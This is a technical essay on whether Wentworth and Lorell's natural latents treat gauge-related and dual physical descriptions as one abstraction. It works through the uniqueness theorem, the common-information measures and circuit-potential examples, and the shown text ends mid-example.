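# Do natural latents treat dual and gauge-related descriptions as one abstraction?

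## What is a natural latent, and why ask about gauge and duality?

A natural latent is a hidden variable that accounts for all the statistical dependence between two parts of the world, and that an observer can work out from either part alone. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use the idea to address a problem from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions while using quite different internal variables, so agreement about the data does not seem to guarantee agreement in concepts.

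In a 1975 paper, Quine imagined swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new text contradicts the old one, but no observation could favour either, and Quine was content to call them one theory in two vocabularies. He asked whether some rivals that no observation could decide between also resist every such relabelling, and left the question open. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proved that such rivals exist for every consistent theory that postulates infinitely many unobserved entities and whose axioms a computer could list. The theorem applies to theories written in formal logic, and it leaves open whether a working scientist would ever meet such a rival.

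### Two models of one set of data

Wentworth and Lorell work with probability distributions instead of sentences. Two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob (that is, agents who hold probabilities and update them on evidence), each learn a model of the same environment. Both models cover at least two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the agents have converged on the same joint distribution over them:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^A) = P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^B)$$

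Here $M^A$ is Alice's model and $M^B$ is Bob's. Each model also contains a latent, an unobserved variable that the agent uses to explain the observables. Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ may look nothing like Bob's $\Lambda^B$. The agents may even disagree about other observables, as long as they agree about these.

They do have to agree on the split, meaning how they divide the data into $X_1$ and $X_2$, because the same data can have a good natural latent under one split and none under another. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the pieces as separated in space or time, though the mathematics does not require this.

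What Alice wants is a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob happens to use to explain the observables. To state this she needs a measure of how far one variable fixes another, and conditional entropy is that measure:

$$H(A \mid B) = -\sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2 P(a \mid b)$$

The conditional entropy $H(A \mid B)$ is the average number of bits that someone who knows $B$ still needs to specify $A$. Suppose $A$ is the roll of a fair die and $B$ is whether the roll is odd or even. Knowing $B$ leaves three equally likely faces, so $H(A \mid B)$ is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. If $B$ were the number itself, the conditional entropy would be zero. In general, $H(A \mid B) = 0$ exactly when $A$ is a function of $B$.

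Two conditions make a latent natural. One is mediation:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The observables are independent given the latent $\Lambda$. Someone who knows $\Lambda$ cannot improve a prediction of $X_2$ by looking at $X_1$, so the latent explains all the dependence between them. Wentworth and Lorell require this of both Alice's and Bob's latents, reasoning that anyone modeling how things arise would normally aim for it.

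The other is the redundancy condition:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Each observable alone determines the latent. Their example is a photograph of a bicycle cut into small patches. The bicycle's colour satisfies the condition to the extent that any one patch reveals it. A weaker version, stochastic redundancy, requires only that $X_2$ add no information about $\Lambda$ once $X_1$ is known, and vice versa. This version allows latents that include random noise not recorded in any observable.

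The standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two chunks of the gas, meaning the position and velocity of every molecule in each. An observer who does not yet know the temperature can estimate it very precisely from either chunk, which gives the redundancy condition. Molecular chaos removes nearly every other connection between distant chunks, so their detailed states are close to independent given the temperature, which gives mediation. The chunks need to be far apart because neighbouring chunks affect each other through collisions at their common border, which temperature does not account for.

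This case shows why one condition is not enough. Temperature together with the full state of the first chunk still mediates, but that latent cannot be determined from the second chunk. Either chunk is enough to determine whether the gas is hotter than 300 kelvin, but that fact does not explain why both chunks look like gas at 340 kelvin and not at 380. Temperature itself explains the dependence and can be determined from either chunk. Its units do not matter, because a latent in kelvin and a latent in degrees Fahrenheit are isomorphic, meaning that each is a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two natural latents over the same observables are isomorphic in this sense, so *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post on the same construction, describes the natural latent as unique up to isomorphism.

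A die of unknown bias shows why the split into observables matters. The rolls are independent given the bias, so mediation holds however they are grouped, but redundancy depends on the grouping. If each observable is a single roll, it gives almost no information about the bias. If Alice and Bob split 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500, each batch typically gives the chance of a six to within about two percentage points, so the two estimates nearly agree. Wentworth and Lorell also consider keeping all 1,000 rolls separate, since any 999 of them yield about the same estimate of the bias. They prefer the two batches because their bound on the error grows with the number of observables.

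### When an exact natural latent exists

In both examples the conditions hold only nearly. Exact natural latents are much rarer, and Wentworth and Lorell characterise them in a few lines. Suppose $\Lambda$ is an exact natural latent over two observables. By the redundancy condition there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \quad\text{with probability } 1.$$

This is a deterministic constraint between the observables, a quantity that one can compute from either observable, always with the same result. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ must be independent given its value. Conversely, if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint, that value meets both conditions. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

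Here is a small example, which is not one of theirs but follows from the definitions. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ each run from 1 to 4, and suppose they are always both low (1 or 2) or both high (3 or 4), with the eight possible pairs equally likely. "Low or high" is then an exact natural latent worth one bit. Now suppose the four matching pairs (1 with 1, 2 with 2 and so on) are each three times as likely as each of the other four. "Low or high" is still the most that both observables reveal with certainty. But within the low half, $X_1$ now helps to predict $X_2$, so mediation fails and there is no exact natural latent.

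The post *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* illustrates this with a graph that has a line between each value of $X_1$ and each value of $X_2$ that can occur with it. Any variable that can be computed from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone must be constant across each connected cluster of lines, so the most informative such variable is the one that identifies the cluster. The small example has two clusters, but the die example has only one if every face has some chance of coming up, because any batch of 500 rolls could occur with any other. Only a constant can then be computed with certainty from each batch, so the die's bias is never an exact natural latent over finite batches.

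The same post connects the existence condition to older information theory. The entropy of that cluster name is the Gács–Körner common information, the most information that both parties can extract with certainty. Wyner's common information is the least information a latent can carry about the observables while satisfying mediation exactly. Mutual information, the usual measure of how many bits of information one variable provides about another, lies between these two. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal, which they usually are not. For a fair bit and a copy that flips with probability 10 percent, the Gács–Körner common information is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's common information is 0.873 bits.

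A small amount of noise can therefore destroy an exact natural latent. Two perfect copies of a fair bit have an exact natural latent of one bit. If the second copy is replaced by a fresh coin flip with probability 1 percent, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but the extractable part drops to zero because every pair of values is now possible. Correlated Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, which are common in physics, also have no exact natural latent unless the correlation is perfect. Most practical uses therefore depend on the approximate theorems.

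### Gauge freedom and duality

Wentworth and Lorell want their result to bear on science. They are motivated partly by the question of when an old theory's concepts are guaranteed to carry over into a new one, as when general relativity has to reproduce Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. Physics also has two well-studied kinds of case in which descriptions differ internally but make the same predictions, and these are much closer to Quine's worry than swapped words are.

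The simpler of them is gauge freedom, the freedom to change a description without changing any observable prediction. Suppose Alice and Bob survey a mountain. Alice measures from sea level and puts the hut at 1,200 metres and the summit at 1,900. Bob measures from the valley floor and gets 400 and 1,100. They disagree about both heights but agree that the climb from hut to summit is 700 metres. Of these figures, only the climb affects the energy needed to haul a load up. HyperPhysics' *Zero Potential Energy* explains that the zero of potential energy is arbitrary and that only changes in potential energy have physical significance. Alice's height for the hut is gauge-variant because it changes when the zero level changes, while the climb is gauge-invariant. If the two surveyors agree to measure from sea level, they have made a gauge fixing, a rule that picks one description from each set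 of gauge-related ones.

The same pattern appears in physics. In Newtonian gravity, adding the same amount to the potential everywhere in space leaves every force unchanged, even if that amount varies over time. In electromagnetism, many potentials give the same measurable field, and according to Giulini (2026), in *The Meaning and Facets of Symmetry in Physics*, the measurable fields correspond to whole classes of gauge-related potentials. Mathematics alone does not settle which changes are gauge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hole Argument as a Template for Analyzing Gauge Freedoms* points out that one can map any flat plane in three-dimensional space perfectly onto any other, but nobody concludes that they are all the same plane. We have to decide on physical grounds, above all whether the change could show up in anything observable and whether the laws can determine which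 version occurs.

A duality is an exact correspondence between two theories, or two settings of one theory, that look different. De Haro and Cinti (2025), in *Dualities in Physics*, describe a theory as a set of states, a set of quantities and a dynamics. A duality pairs the states and quantities of two theories one to one, respecting the dynamics and preserving the value of every quantity. Their introductory example is quantum mechanics, which Heisenberg formulated with matrices and Schrödinger with waves. Physicists treated the two versions as rivals until von Neumann showed in 1932 that they have the same content. Physicists call the map between the two sides of a duality a dictionary. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) warns philosophers about this word because the entries need not preserve meaning. For example, bosonization, a rigorous duality, matches a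 theory of bosons with a theory of fermions, even though the two words refer to different families of quantum particles.

A duality alone does not make two theories equivalent. De Haro and Cinti think it reasonable to call duals equivalent when physicists take both to describe one system, but out of the question when the duals describe two separate systems. This matters for the first assumption about Alice and Bob, because agents who model different systems may have no shared observables to agree on. Duals can also differ in gauge freedom. *Geometries of Quantum Field Theories* (2026) notes that one theory's gauge fields, and the gauge freedom that comes with them, can be entirely absent from its dual.

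Philosophers have complained for decades that Quine's problem lacks real examples. De Haro (2021), in *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories*, argues that dualities supply them, though he judges these examples harmless to a cautious scientific realist. Natural latents give another way to examine the same cases. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether each latent is a function of the other, which one can settle by calculation, whereas Quine asked whether one could reinterpret the predicates of one theory to obtain the other.

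The word "redundant" has opposite meanings in gauge theory and in the definition of a natural latent. Physicists often call gauge freedom "gauge redundancy", meaning that it appears in the description but in none of the observables. *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (Berghofer, François and colleagues, 2021) lists other names for it, including "surplus structure" and "descriptive fluff". It also cites a comparison by the physicist Eugene Wigner: one could write the location of a ghost into the equations of physics, and the equations would then have to stay the same wherever the ghost went. The ghost's location is redundant because no observation bears on it. Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition instead concerns information that every observable contains, such as the temperature of a gas, which can be worked out from any chunk of the gas.

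Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss gauge freedom or duality, and no published work seems to apply their theorem to either, so we have to work through examples using the published definitions. We first ask whether the theorem merges gauge-related descriptions, such as the two surveyors' tables of heights, into a single abstraction, and whether it does the same for dual descriptions. We then ask whether and how the answers change when the conditions hold only approximately, or when a translation exists but takes too much computation to carry out.

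## What exactly does the uniqueness theorem make unique?

The uniqueness of natural latents is a corollary. The theorem behind it concerns two latents that each satisfy only one of the two conditions, so neither has to be natural. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies mediation a mediator, and a latent that satisfies the redundancy condition a redund. They prove that any mediator determines any redund. For two observables, with both conditions holding exactly:

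$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda' \mid X_2) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = 0$$

The symbol $\perp$ stands for independence. Someone who knows the mediator $\Lambda$ can work out the redund $\Lambda'$ with certainty. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If there is only one pipe, any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

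### The proof

The exact case needs only elementary probability, at least for variables with finitely many values. By the redundancy condition, $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Take any value $\lambda$ that the mediator can have. Given $\lambda$, the observables are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these two are always equal. For any value $v$ it follows that

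$$P(\Lambda' = v \mid \lambda) = P(f_1(X_1) = v \mid \lambda)\,P(f_2(X_2) = v \mid \lambda) = P(\Lambda' = v \mid \lambda)^2$$

The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1, so given $\lambda$, one value of $\Lambda'$ has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0. Therefore $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams of which variables depend on which. Their main tool is the Dangly Bit Lemma: if $X$ determines $Y$, then any valid diagram containing $X$ stays valid when we add an arrow from $X$ to a new copy of $Y$. They start from the mediation diagram, $X_1 \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow X_2$, and add one copy of $\Lambda'$ to $X_1$ and another to $X_2$. Dropping the observables leaves $\Lambda' \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow \Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself given $\Lambda$, which is equivalent to the equation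 above. The diagrams are more work in the exact case, but they let Wentworth and Lorell add up the errors step by step when the conditions hold only roughly.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. Because it is a redund, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator, meaning that it is a function of every other mediator. It is also the largest redund, since as a mediator it determines every redund. Two natural latents over the same split therefore determine each other, which makes them isomorphic.

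### Same cells, different names

An exact natural latent is a function of $X_1$. Suppose Alice's latent is $\Lambda = f(X_1)$ and Bob's is $g(X_1)$. Each function sorts the possible values of $X_1$ into cells, where two values share a cell if the function gives them the same label. Because the two latents are isomorphic, $f(x) = f(x')$ exactly when $g(x) = g(x')$, for any values $x$ and $x'$ that can occur. Alice and Bob therefore have the same cells and can differ only in how they label them. The same is true for the values of $X_2$.

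The first small example from the previous section is simple enough to check by hand. (This example and its variations below follow from the published definitions, and do not come from a source.) The table gives the probability of each pair of values:

| | $X_2=1$ | $X_2=2$ | $X_2=3$ | $X_2=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1=1$ | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1=2$ | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1=3$ | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
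| $X_1=4$ | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The natural latent is the one-bit block label, "low" or "high". Within the low block, each of the four pairs has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 times 1/2, so the observables are independent given the label.

There are 15 ways to sort the four values of $X_1$ into cells. Four of them give a mediator. These are the ones that keep 1 and 2 apart from 3 and 4, whether or not they also split a block. Only the block label and the trivial sorting, which puts everything in one cell, give a redund. A redund cannot separate 1 from 2, because both occur alongside $X_2 = 1$, and somebody who sees only $X_2 = 1$ could not tell which label applies. The block label is therefore the only sorting that gives both a mediator and a redund.

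Other mediators, such as $X_2$ itself or the full pair of values, are not functions of $X_1$. The theorem implies that all of them determine the block label.

Alice might label the blocks 0 and 1 while Bob labels them "red" and "blue". Both labels are functions of the same observable, so Alice and Bob can work out the full translation by comparing their labels for one low outcome and one high outcome that both have seen. But the theorem matches labels only as names, so if Alice's labels are also numbers that she ranks or adds, it doesn't guarantee that Bob's labels have a matching order or arithmetic.

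Information theorists knew about this kind of uniqueness long before natural latents. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) states that any pair of variables has a largest variable that can be computed from either one alone, and that it is unique up to relabelling. Every exact natural latent is this largest common variable, so the isomorphism result restates this fact in the exact case. Mediation also ensures that the common variable explains all of the dependence between the pair.

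That assurance is missing in the second small example from the previous section, where each matching pair has probability 3/16 and each other pair in its block has probability 1/16. Every mediator still determines "low or high", because that label is still a redund. But the rest of the explanation is no longer unique. Alice could use $X_1$ as her latent and Bob could use $X_2$. Both are mediators, but someone who knows $X_2$ still needs 0.811 bits on average to specify $X_1$, and vice versa.

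### What Alice can guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and on how to split them, and that each one's latent mediates between the parts. They show that Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if Alice's latent is natural.

The "if" half follows from the mediator theorem once both latents are in one model. Alice's latent belongs to her model and Bob's to his, so they initially have no joint distribution. But if Alice's latent is natural, it equals $f_1(X_1)$, which Bob can compute in his own model. Since he agrees with Alice about the observables, $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ with probability 1 in his model too. Alice's latent is therefore a redund in Bob's model, where his own latent is a mediator, so the theorem applies.

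For the converse, suppose Alice has the guarantee, which covers every mediator. $X_1$ is trivially a mediator between $X_1$ and $X_2$, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ gives no further information about it. So if Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent, Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. The same argument applies to $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of each variable separately, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent satisfies mediation by assumption, so it is natural.

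The converse depends on letting Bob use any mediator, even $X_1$, which nobody would offer as a serious explanation of why $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related. Wentworth and Lorell accordingly describe their conditions as the most general ones "absent further constraints". If Alice knew that Bob used only simple latents, for example, or only ones that some physical theory allows, she might get her guarantee from a latent that is not natural. The other half of the theorem would still hold, because a natural latent translates into every mediator, including those in any narrower class.

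The assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator also matters for the converse. A constant is a function of everything, so if Alice's latent were a constant, her guarantee would hold trivially and be useless.

Translation may also work in only one direction. If Bob's latent is $X_1$ in the first table, he can determine Alice's block label, but Alice cannot recover $X_1$ from the label, which omits one bit of it. The two latents are isomorphic only if Bob's is natural as well.

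### Breaking the premises one at a time

The first table also shows what goes wrong without each premise.

*Agreement on the observables.* Suppose Bob believes that all 16 pairs are equally likely. In his model the observables are independent, so a constant is a valid mediator, and Alice's block label is not a function of a constant. The exact proof still works without full agreement as long as Bob assigns probability zero to every pair that Alice rules out, because then $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ still holds with certainty in his model.

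*A shared split.* Each observable in the table consists of two bits, a block bit and a private bit that records which of the block's two values occurred. The data are therefore four bits, and the two block bits are always equal. Alice groups them as before, with a block bit and a private bit in each observable. Bob puts both block bits into his first observable and both private bits into his second. He agrees with Alice about the probability of every combination of the four bits, but his two observables are independent, so his natural latent is a constant, while hers carries one bit.

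The theorem requires mediation in both models. Suppose Bob memorises the table and has no latent, or a constant one. He predicts exactly as well as Alice, but her label is not a function of his latent, because his latent does not explain the dependence between the observables.

Of the three premises, the shared split seems the easiest to overlook. Anyone who claims that two descriptions share a natural latent has to specify a shared split.

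### Largest redund, smallest mediator

The previous section mentioned two older measures of what a pair of variables shares. The mediator theorem explains how they are related. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) gives both in compact form, which in the present notation is

$$C_{GK} = \max_{f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)} H(f_1(X_1)), \qquad C_W = \min_{\Lambda:\, X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda} I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2)$$

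The first is the Gács–Körner common information, which is the entropy of the largest redund. The second, where $I$ stands for mutual information, comes from Wyner's *The common information of two dependent random variables* (1975). Every mediator determines every redund, so the smallest mediator carries at least as much information as the largest redund, which gives $C_{GK} \le C_W$.

The same theorem shows why an exact natural latent exists precisely when the two are equal. If a natural latent exists, they are equal because it is both the largest redund and the smallest mediator. For the converse, let $R$ be the largest redund and let $\Lambda$ be a mediator that attains Wyner's minimum. By the theorem, $\Lambda$ determines $R$. If $R$ and $\Lambda$ carry the same amount of information about the observables, then $\Lambda$ adds no information about them once $R$ is known. The observables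 therefore have the same distribution given $R$ as given $\Lambda$, so they are independent given $R$. This makes $R$ a mediator as well as a redund, and therefore a natural latent.

The two small examples come out as follows. The last entry uses Wyner's result for a noisy copy of a fair bit.

| | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight pairs equally likely | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
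| Matching pairs three times as likely | 1 bit | 1.189 bits | 1.610 bits |

In the second row the largest redund falls 0.610 bits short of what a full explanation needs.

One can quickly test a table for an exact natural latent without computing either measure. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (Wang, Ishwar and Rane, 2014) merges any values of $X_1$ that lead to the same prediction about $X_2$, then does the same for the values of $X_2$. Its results imply that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the merged variables determine each other. In the first table, $X_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2 whether $X_1$ is 1 or 2, so those two values of $X_1$ merge, as do 3 and 4. Merging on both sides leaves "low" and "high" for each variable, which determine each other. In the weighted table, $X_2 = 1$ has probability 3/4 when $X_1 = 1$ and 1/4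 when $X_1 = 2$. Nothing merges, and the observables do not determine each other. Merging keeps only what each variable reveals about the other, and *Separable Computation of Information Measures* proves that this leaves both kinds of common information unchanged.

Wang and colleagues study these distributions because of a problem in cryptography. Alice and Bob want to draw a random pair of values from a given joint distribution, one value each, without either learning more about the other's value than their own value implies. If they can communicate only over an ordinary noiseless channel, they can do this for exactly those distributions in which common information equals mutual information, which are the ones with an exact natural latent. For the first table, Alice flips a coin to choose the block and announces the result, then each privately picks one of the block's two values. The announcement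 reveals nothing more about the other's value, because each person's own value already reveals the block. No such protocol exists for the weighted table, because the private choices would have to be correlated.

The exact conditions have appeared before under another name. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes a common core $Q$ that "perfectly resolves" two variables $X$ and $Y$, meaning that $I(X;Y \mid Q) = 0$ (mediation) and $H(Q \mid X) = H(Q \mid Y) = 0$ (redundancy).

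### What survives under the stochastic definition

So far every natural latent has been a function of the data. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell worked with stochastic redundancy instead. For two observables, the full stochastic definition consists of three equations:

$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0, \qquad I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) = 0, \qquad I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) = 0$$

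The first is mediation. The other two are stochastic redundancy, under which both observables may leave the latent partly unknown.

Suppose Alice takes the block label from the first table and appends a coin flip that has nothing to do with the data. The observables are still independent given her latent, and neither observable adds any information about the coin. All three equations hold, so the label and the coin together are a stochastic natural latent. If Bob appends a coin of his own, his latent is one too. The two latents are not fully isomorphic, because each agent would need one more bit to specify the other's coin, so neither latent is a function of the other. The deterministic definition excludes both latents, since no observable determines either coin.

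Every exact stochastic natural latent is the block label plus appended noise of this kind. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) studies the same three quantities, and one step of its proof shows why. By the last two equations, the distribution of $\Lambda$ given a pair of values depends only on $X_1$, and also only on $X_2$. Moving along a row of the table leaves $X_1$ unchanged, and moving along a column leaves $X_2$ unchanged, so neither move can alter the distribution of $\Lambda$. Such moves can reach any possible pair in a block from any other, so the distribution is the same throughout the block, and $\Lambda$ carries no information about the data beyond which block they fall in. Since $\Lambda$ is a mediator, it must also determine the block label.

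Csirmaz also proves that a $\Lambda$ satisfying all three equations exists only if the observables are independent within every block. An exact stochastic natural latent therefore exists if and only if a deterministic one does. Getting from a stochastic latent to a deterministic one is much harder when the latents are approximate, and a valid proof appeared only in August 2026, in a sequel to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

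The remaining guarantee is only that Bob's latent contains everything Alice's latent reveals about the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$. He can therefore produce a variable with the right statistics by adding random noise to his latent, but he cannot reproduce the particular results of Alice's coin.

Even this weaker guarantee needs an extra premise, which Wentworth and Lorell call independent latents. Alice's latent and Bob's must be independent of each other given the data. A variation on the coin example shows why. Alice again appends a fair coin to the block label. Bob appends a bit that copies her coin when $X_1$ is odd and reverses it when $X_1$ is even. Bob's bit alone is as random as Alice's coin and independent of the data, so both latents are stochastic natural latents. But comparing the two bits reveals whether $X_1$ is odd, which together with the block label gives $X_1$ exactly. Alice's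 latent therefore adds a full bit of information about the data to Bob's, even though each latent on its own reveals only the block.

Alice can always restore the premise by replacing her coin flip with a new one that Bob has no access to. Under the deterministic definition she does not need to, because her latent is a function of the data and has no randomness of its own that could be correlated with Bob's latent.

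The choice between the definitions therefore matters for anything that appears in a model but has no effect on the observables, such as the location of Wigner's ghost. Alice could add that location to a stochastic natural latent and the result would still count as natural, but she could not add it to a deterministic one, because no observable reveals the location.

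## Do gauge-variant quantities fail the redundancy condition?

Gauge-variant quantities usually fail the redundancy condition because, like the ghost's location, they are not revealed by any observable. They can satisfy it when an agent fixes the gauge or when the observables record the arbitrary choice. Some gauge-invariant quantities also fail it. A small electrical circuit shows most of this. The numerical examples below, like the earlier ones, are derived from Wentworth and Lorell's definitions rather than taken from a source.

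### Two meters and an arbitrary zero

Two digital meters measure the voltage $V$ across a circuit component. $V$ is a whole number of volts from 0 to 3, with all four values equally likely. Each meter displays $V$ followed by one decimal digit of random noise, independent of the other meter's noise. When $V$ is 2, the meters might show 2.7 and 2.1. These readings are the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$.

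Alice's latent is $V$. She can get it from either meter by dropping the decimal, and once she knows it, only independent noise remains in the readings. Both conditions hold exactly, so $V$ is a natural latent containing 2 bits.

Bob prefers to think about the electric potential at each of the component's two terminals, $a$ on the left and $b$ on the right, with $V = b - a$. As with the surveyors' heights, he has to choose a zero point. He uses a cycle of eight values, 0 to 7, where one step up from 7 is 0. This lets him treat every zero point as equally likely, which is impossible on an endless line of whole numbers. If $V$ is 2, his pair $(a, b)$ is equally likely to be (0, 2), (1, 3) and so on, up to (6, 0) and (7, 1).

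Bob's pair is a mediator, because it fixes $V$ and the meters are independent given $V$. But neither meter gives any information about his zero point:

$$H(a, b \mid X_1) = H(a \mid X_1) = \log_2 8 = 3 \text{ bits}$$

The first equality holds because $X_1$ reveals $V$, so anyone who also had $a$ could work out $b$. The same goes for $X_2$. Bob's pair therefore fails the redundancy condition and is not natural. Alice's latent is still a function of his, as the mediator theorem requires, since Bob only has to subtract. Here are four possible latents for the two meters:

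| Latent $\Lambda$ | Dependence left between the meters, $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ | Bits still needed given one meter, $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage $V$ | 0 | 0 |
| Both potentials | 0 | 3 |
| Left potential only | 2 | 3 |
| Whether $V$ is odd or even | 1 | 0 |

The left potential on its own is worse than the pair, because it does nothing to explain why the meters agree.

The argument extends well beyond circuits. If we choose one representative from each set of gauge-related descriptions, we can write any description as a pair $(c, g)$, where $c$ identifies the set and $g$ is the change that turns the representative into that description. *Representational schemes for theories with symmetry* (Gomes, 2025) uses this decomposition for both gauge theories and general relativity. In Bob's case, $c$ is the voltage and $g$ is the left potential. We now assume that, given $c$,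 the observables are independent of $g$ and every $g$ has some chance of occurring.

Let $Q$ be any quantity in the description that $X_1$ determines. Given $c$, $Q$ depends only on $g$, so it is independent of $X_1$. But $Q$ is also a function of $X_1$, so it is independent of itself and can have only one value for each $c$. $Q$ is therefore the same for every $g$, which means it is gauge-invariant. Under these two assumptions, every gauge-variant quantity fails the redundancy condition.

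### Fixing the zero

The assumption that every $g$ has some chance of occurring fails when Bob fixes the gauge. Suppose he always sets the left terminal's potential to 0. His pair is then $(0, V)$, either meter determines it, and his latent is isomorphic to Alice's.

The potential that Bob now uses is gauge-invariant, so this is not a case of a gauge-variant quantity passing the condition. He can apply his rule to any of his old pairs by subtracting the left potential from both entries, so (5, 7) and (1, 3) both become (0, 2). All eight pairs with the same voltage give the same result. "The potential of the right terminal when the left one is at zero" is another name for the voltage. Gomes points out that gauge-fixed quantities in general are invariant combinations of the original ones, and he rejects the common idea that gauge fixing damages a theory's symmetry.

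Suppose a third agent, Carol, sets the right terminal to zero instead. When $V$ is 2, Bob has (0, 2) and Carol has (-2, 0). Bob can convert his pair to hers by subtracting $V$ from both entries, so he needs no information beyond the voltage. Gomes shows that the change from one complete gauge fixing to another depends only on the invariant content. Agents who fix the gauge by different rules can therefore still have isomorphic latents.

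Gomes requires such a rule to allow at least one description of every physical situation (universality) and no more than one (uniqueness). In the circuit, each requirement corresponds to a premise or condition of the theorem. If Bob's rule is only that the left potential must be even, it fails uniqueness. Four options remain for each voltage, so his pair of potentials still has 2 bits of uncertainty given either meter's reading. If his rule is that the left potential is 0 and the right one is 1 or 2, it fails universality, because he can't describe a component at 0 or 3 volts. His model then gives those readings probability zero, so he and Alice no longer agree on the observables.

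A gauge-fixing rule also has to use information that the observables contain. The two surveyors put the hut at 1,200 and 400 metres. For this one mountain, Bob's heights are Alice's minus 800, so each table is a function of the other. But if the height of the hut and the climb to the summit are both uncertain, and the only observables are two winches that record the energy needed to haul a load from hut to summit, then either winch reveals the climb but neither reveals how far the hut is above the sea. Alice's table is then not natural, even though she always measures from sea level, whereas a table of heights measured from the hut would be.

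Even a shared rule can give different answers when agents apply it to different data. Suppose one instrument is connected to the left and middle of three terminals in a row, and another to the middle and right. If the rule is that the leftmost terminal in view has potential 0, the middle terminal has potential 0 in the second instrument's data but may have potential 3 in the first's. The redundancy condition requires the same value from both. The same problem arises in real gauge theories. Gomes discusses Coulomb gauge, a standard rule for choosing the potentials in electromagnetism, under which the value at one point depends on the fields elsewhere. If two physicists apply it separately to overlapping regions, they can get different potentials in the overlap. Their results are still consistent if they are gauge-related there.

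### Random zeros and printed zeros

Bob's pair with its random zero satisfies stochastic redundancy, just as Alice's block label did with a coin flip appended. Once the first reading is known, the second adds no information about the voltage or the zero.

Wentworth and Lorell say that in an earlier version of their paper, the stochastic definition added an "ugly and confusing caveat" to everything. They had kept the definition because it was more general. It also has a practical advantage, which they describe in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One can search a dataset for stochastic natural latents by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Bob's pair and the two meter readings would pass that test. Wentworth and Lorell would then compute the deterministic constraint between the variables. For the two meters, that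 constraint is the voltage, so the search would end with Alice's latent and discard the zero.

Now suppose the meters also print Bob's zero. A common source picks a value of $a$ at random and sends it to both meters, which display it beside the voltage. Either display now determines the whole pair $(a, b)$, which is a natural latent of 5 bits. Alice's voltage is still a redund but no longer a natural latent, because both meters print the same zero, which leaves 3 bits of dependence between the displays once the voltage is known.

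In this version, shifting both potentials changes what the meters display, so the shift is not a gauge change with respect to these observables. The currents in the circuit still don't depend on the zero, but the zero is now a recorded fact, like the sea level used in two printed atlases. If both atlases give the hut's height above the sea, that height passes the redundancy condition, whichever zero a physicist would choose for calculating energies.

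This works only if both meters print the same zero. If only the first prints it, the second still leaves 3 bits of the pair unknown, and the voltage is again the natural latent. The voltage is also the natural latent if each meter prints its own independent zero, because a reader can then recover $V$ from either display by subtraction but cannot work out the other meter's zero.

### A gauge-invariant quantity that fails

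Given the two assumptions, the general argument above shows that any quantity that passes the redundancy condition is gauge-invariant. However, some gauge-invariant quantities fail the condition.

Two strips of paper are glued end to end at two joints to form a loop, and an arrow painted at each joint marks which way is up. Each strip has the sign +1 if it carries "up" at one joint to "up" at the other, and −1 if a half-twist turns "up" into "down". The signs are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The observables are these two signs, which people can read because the painted arrows give them a fixed reference frame.

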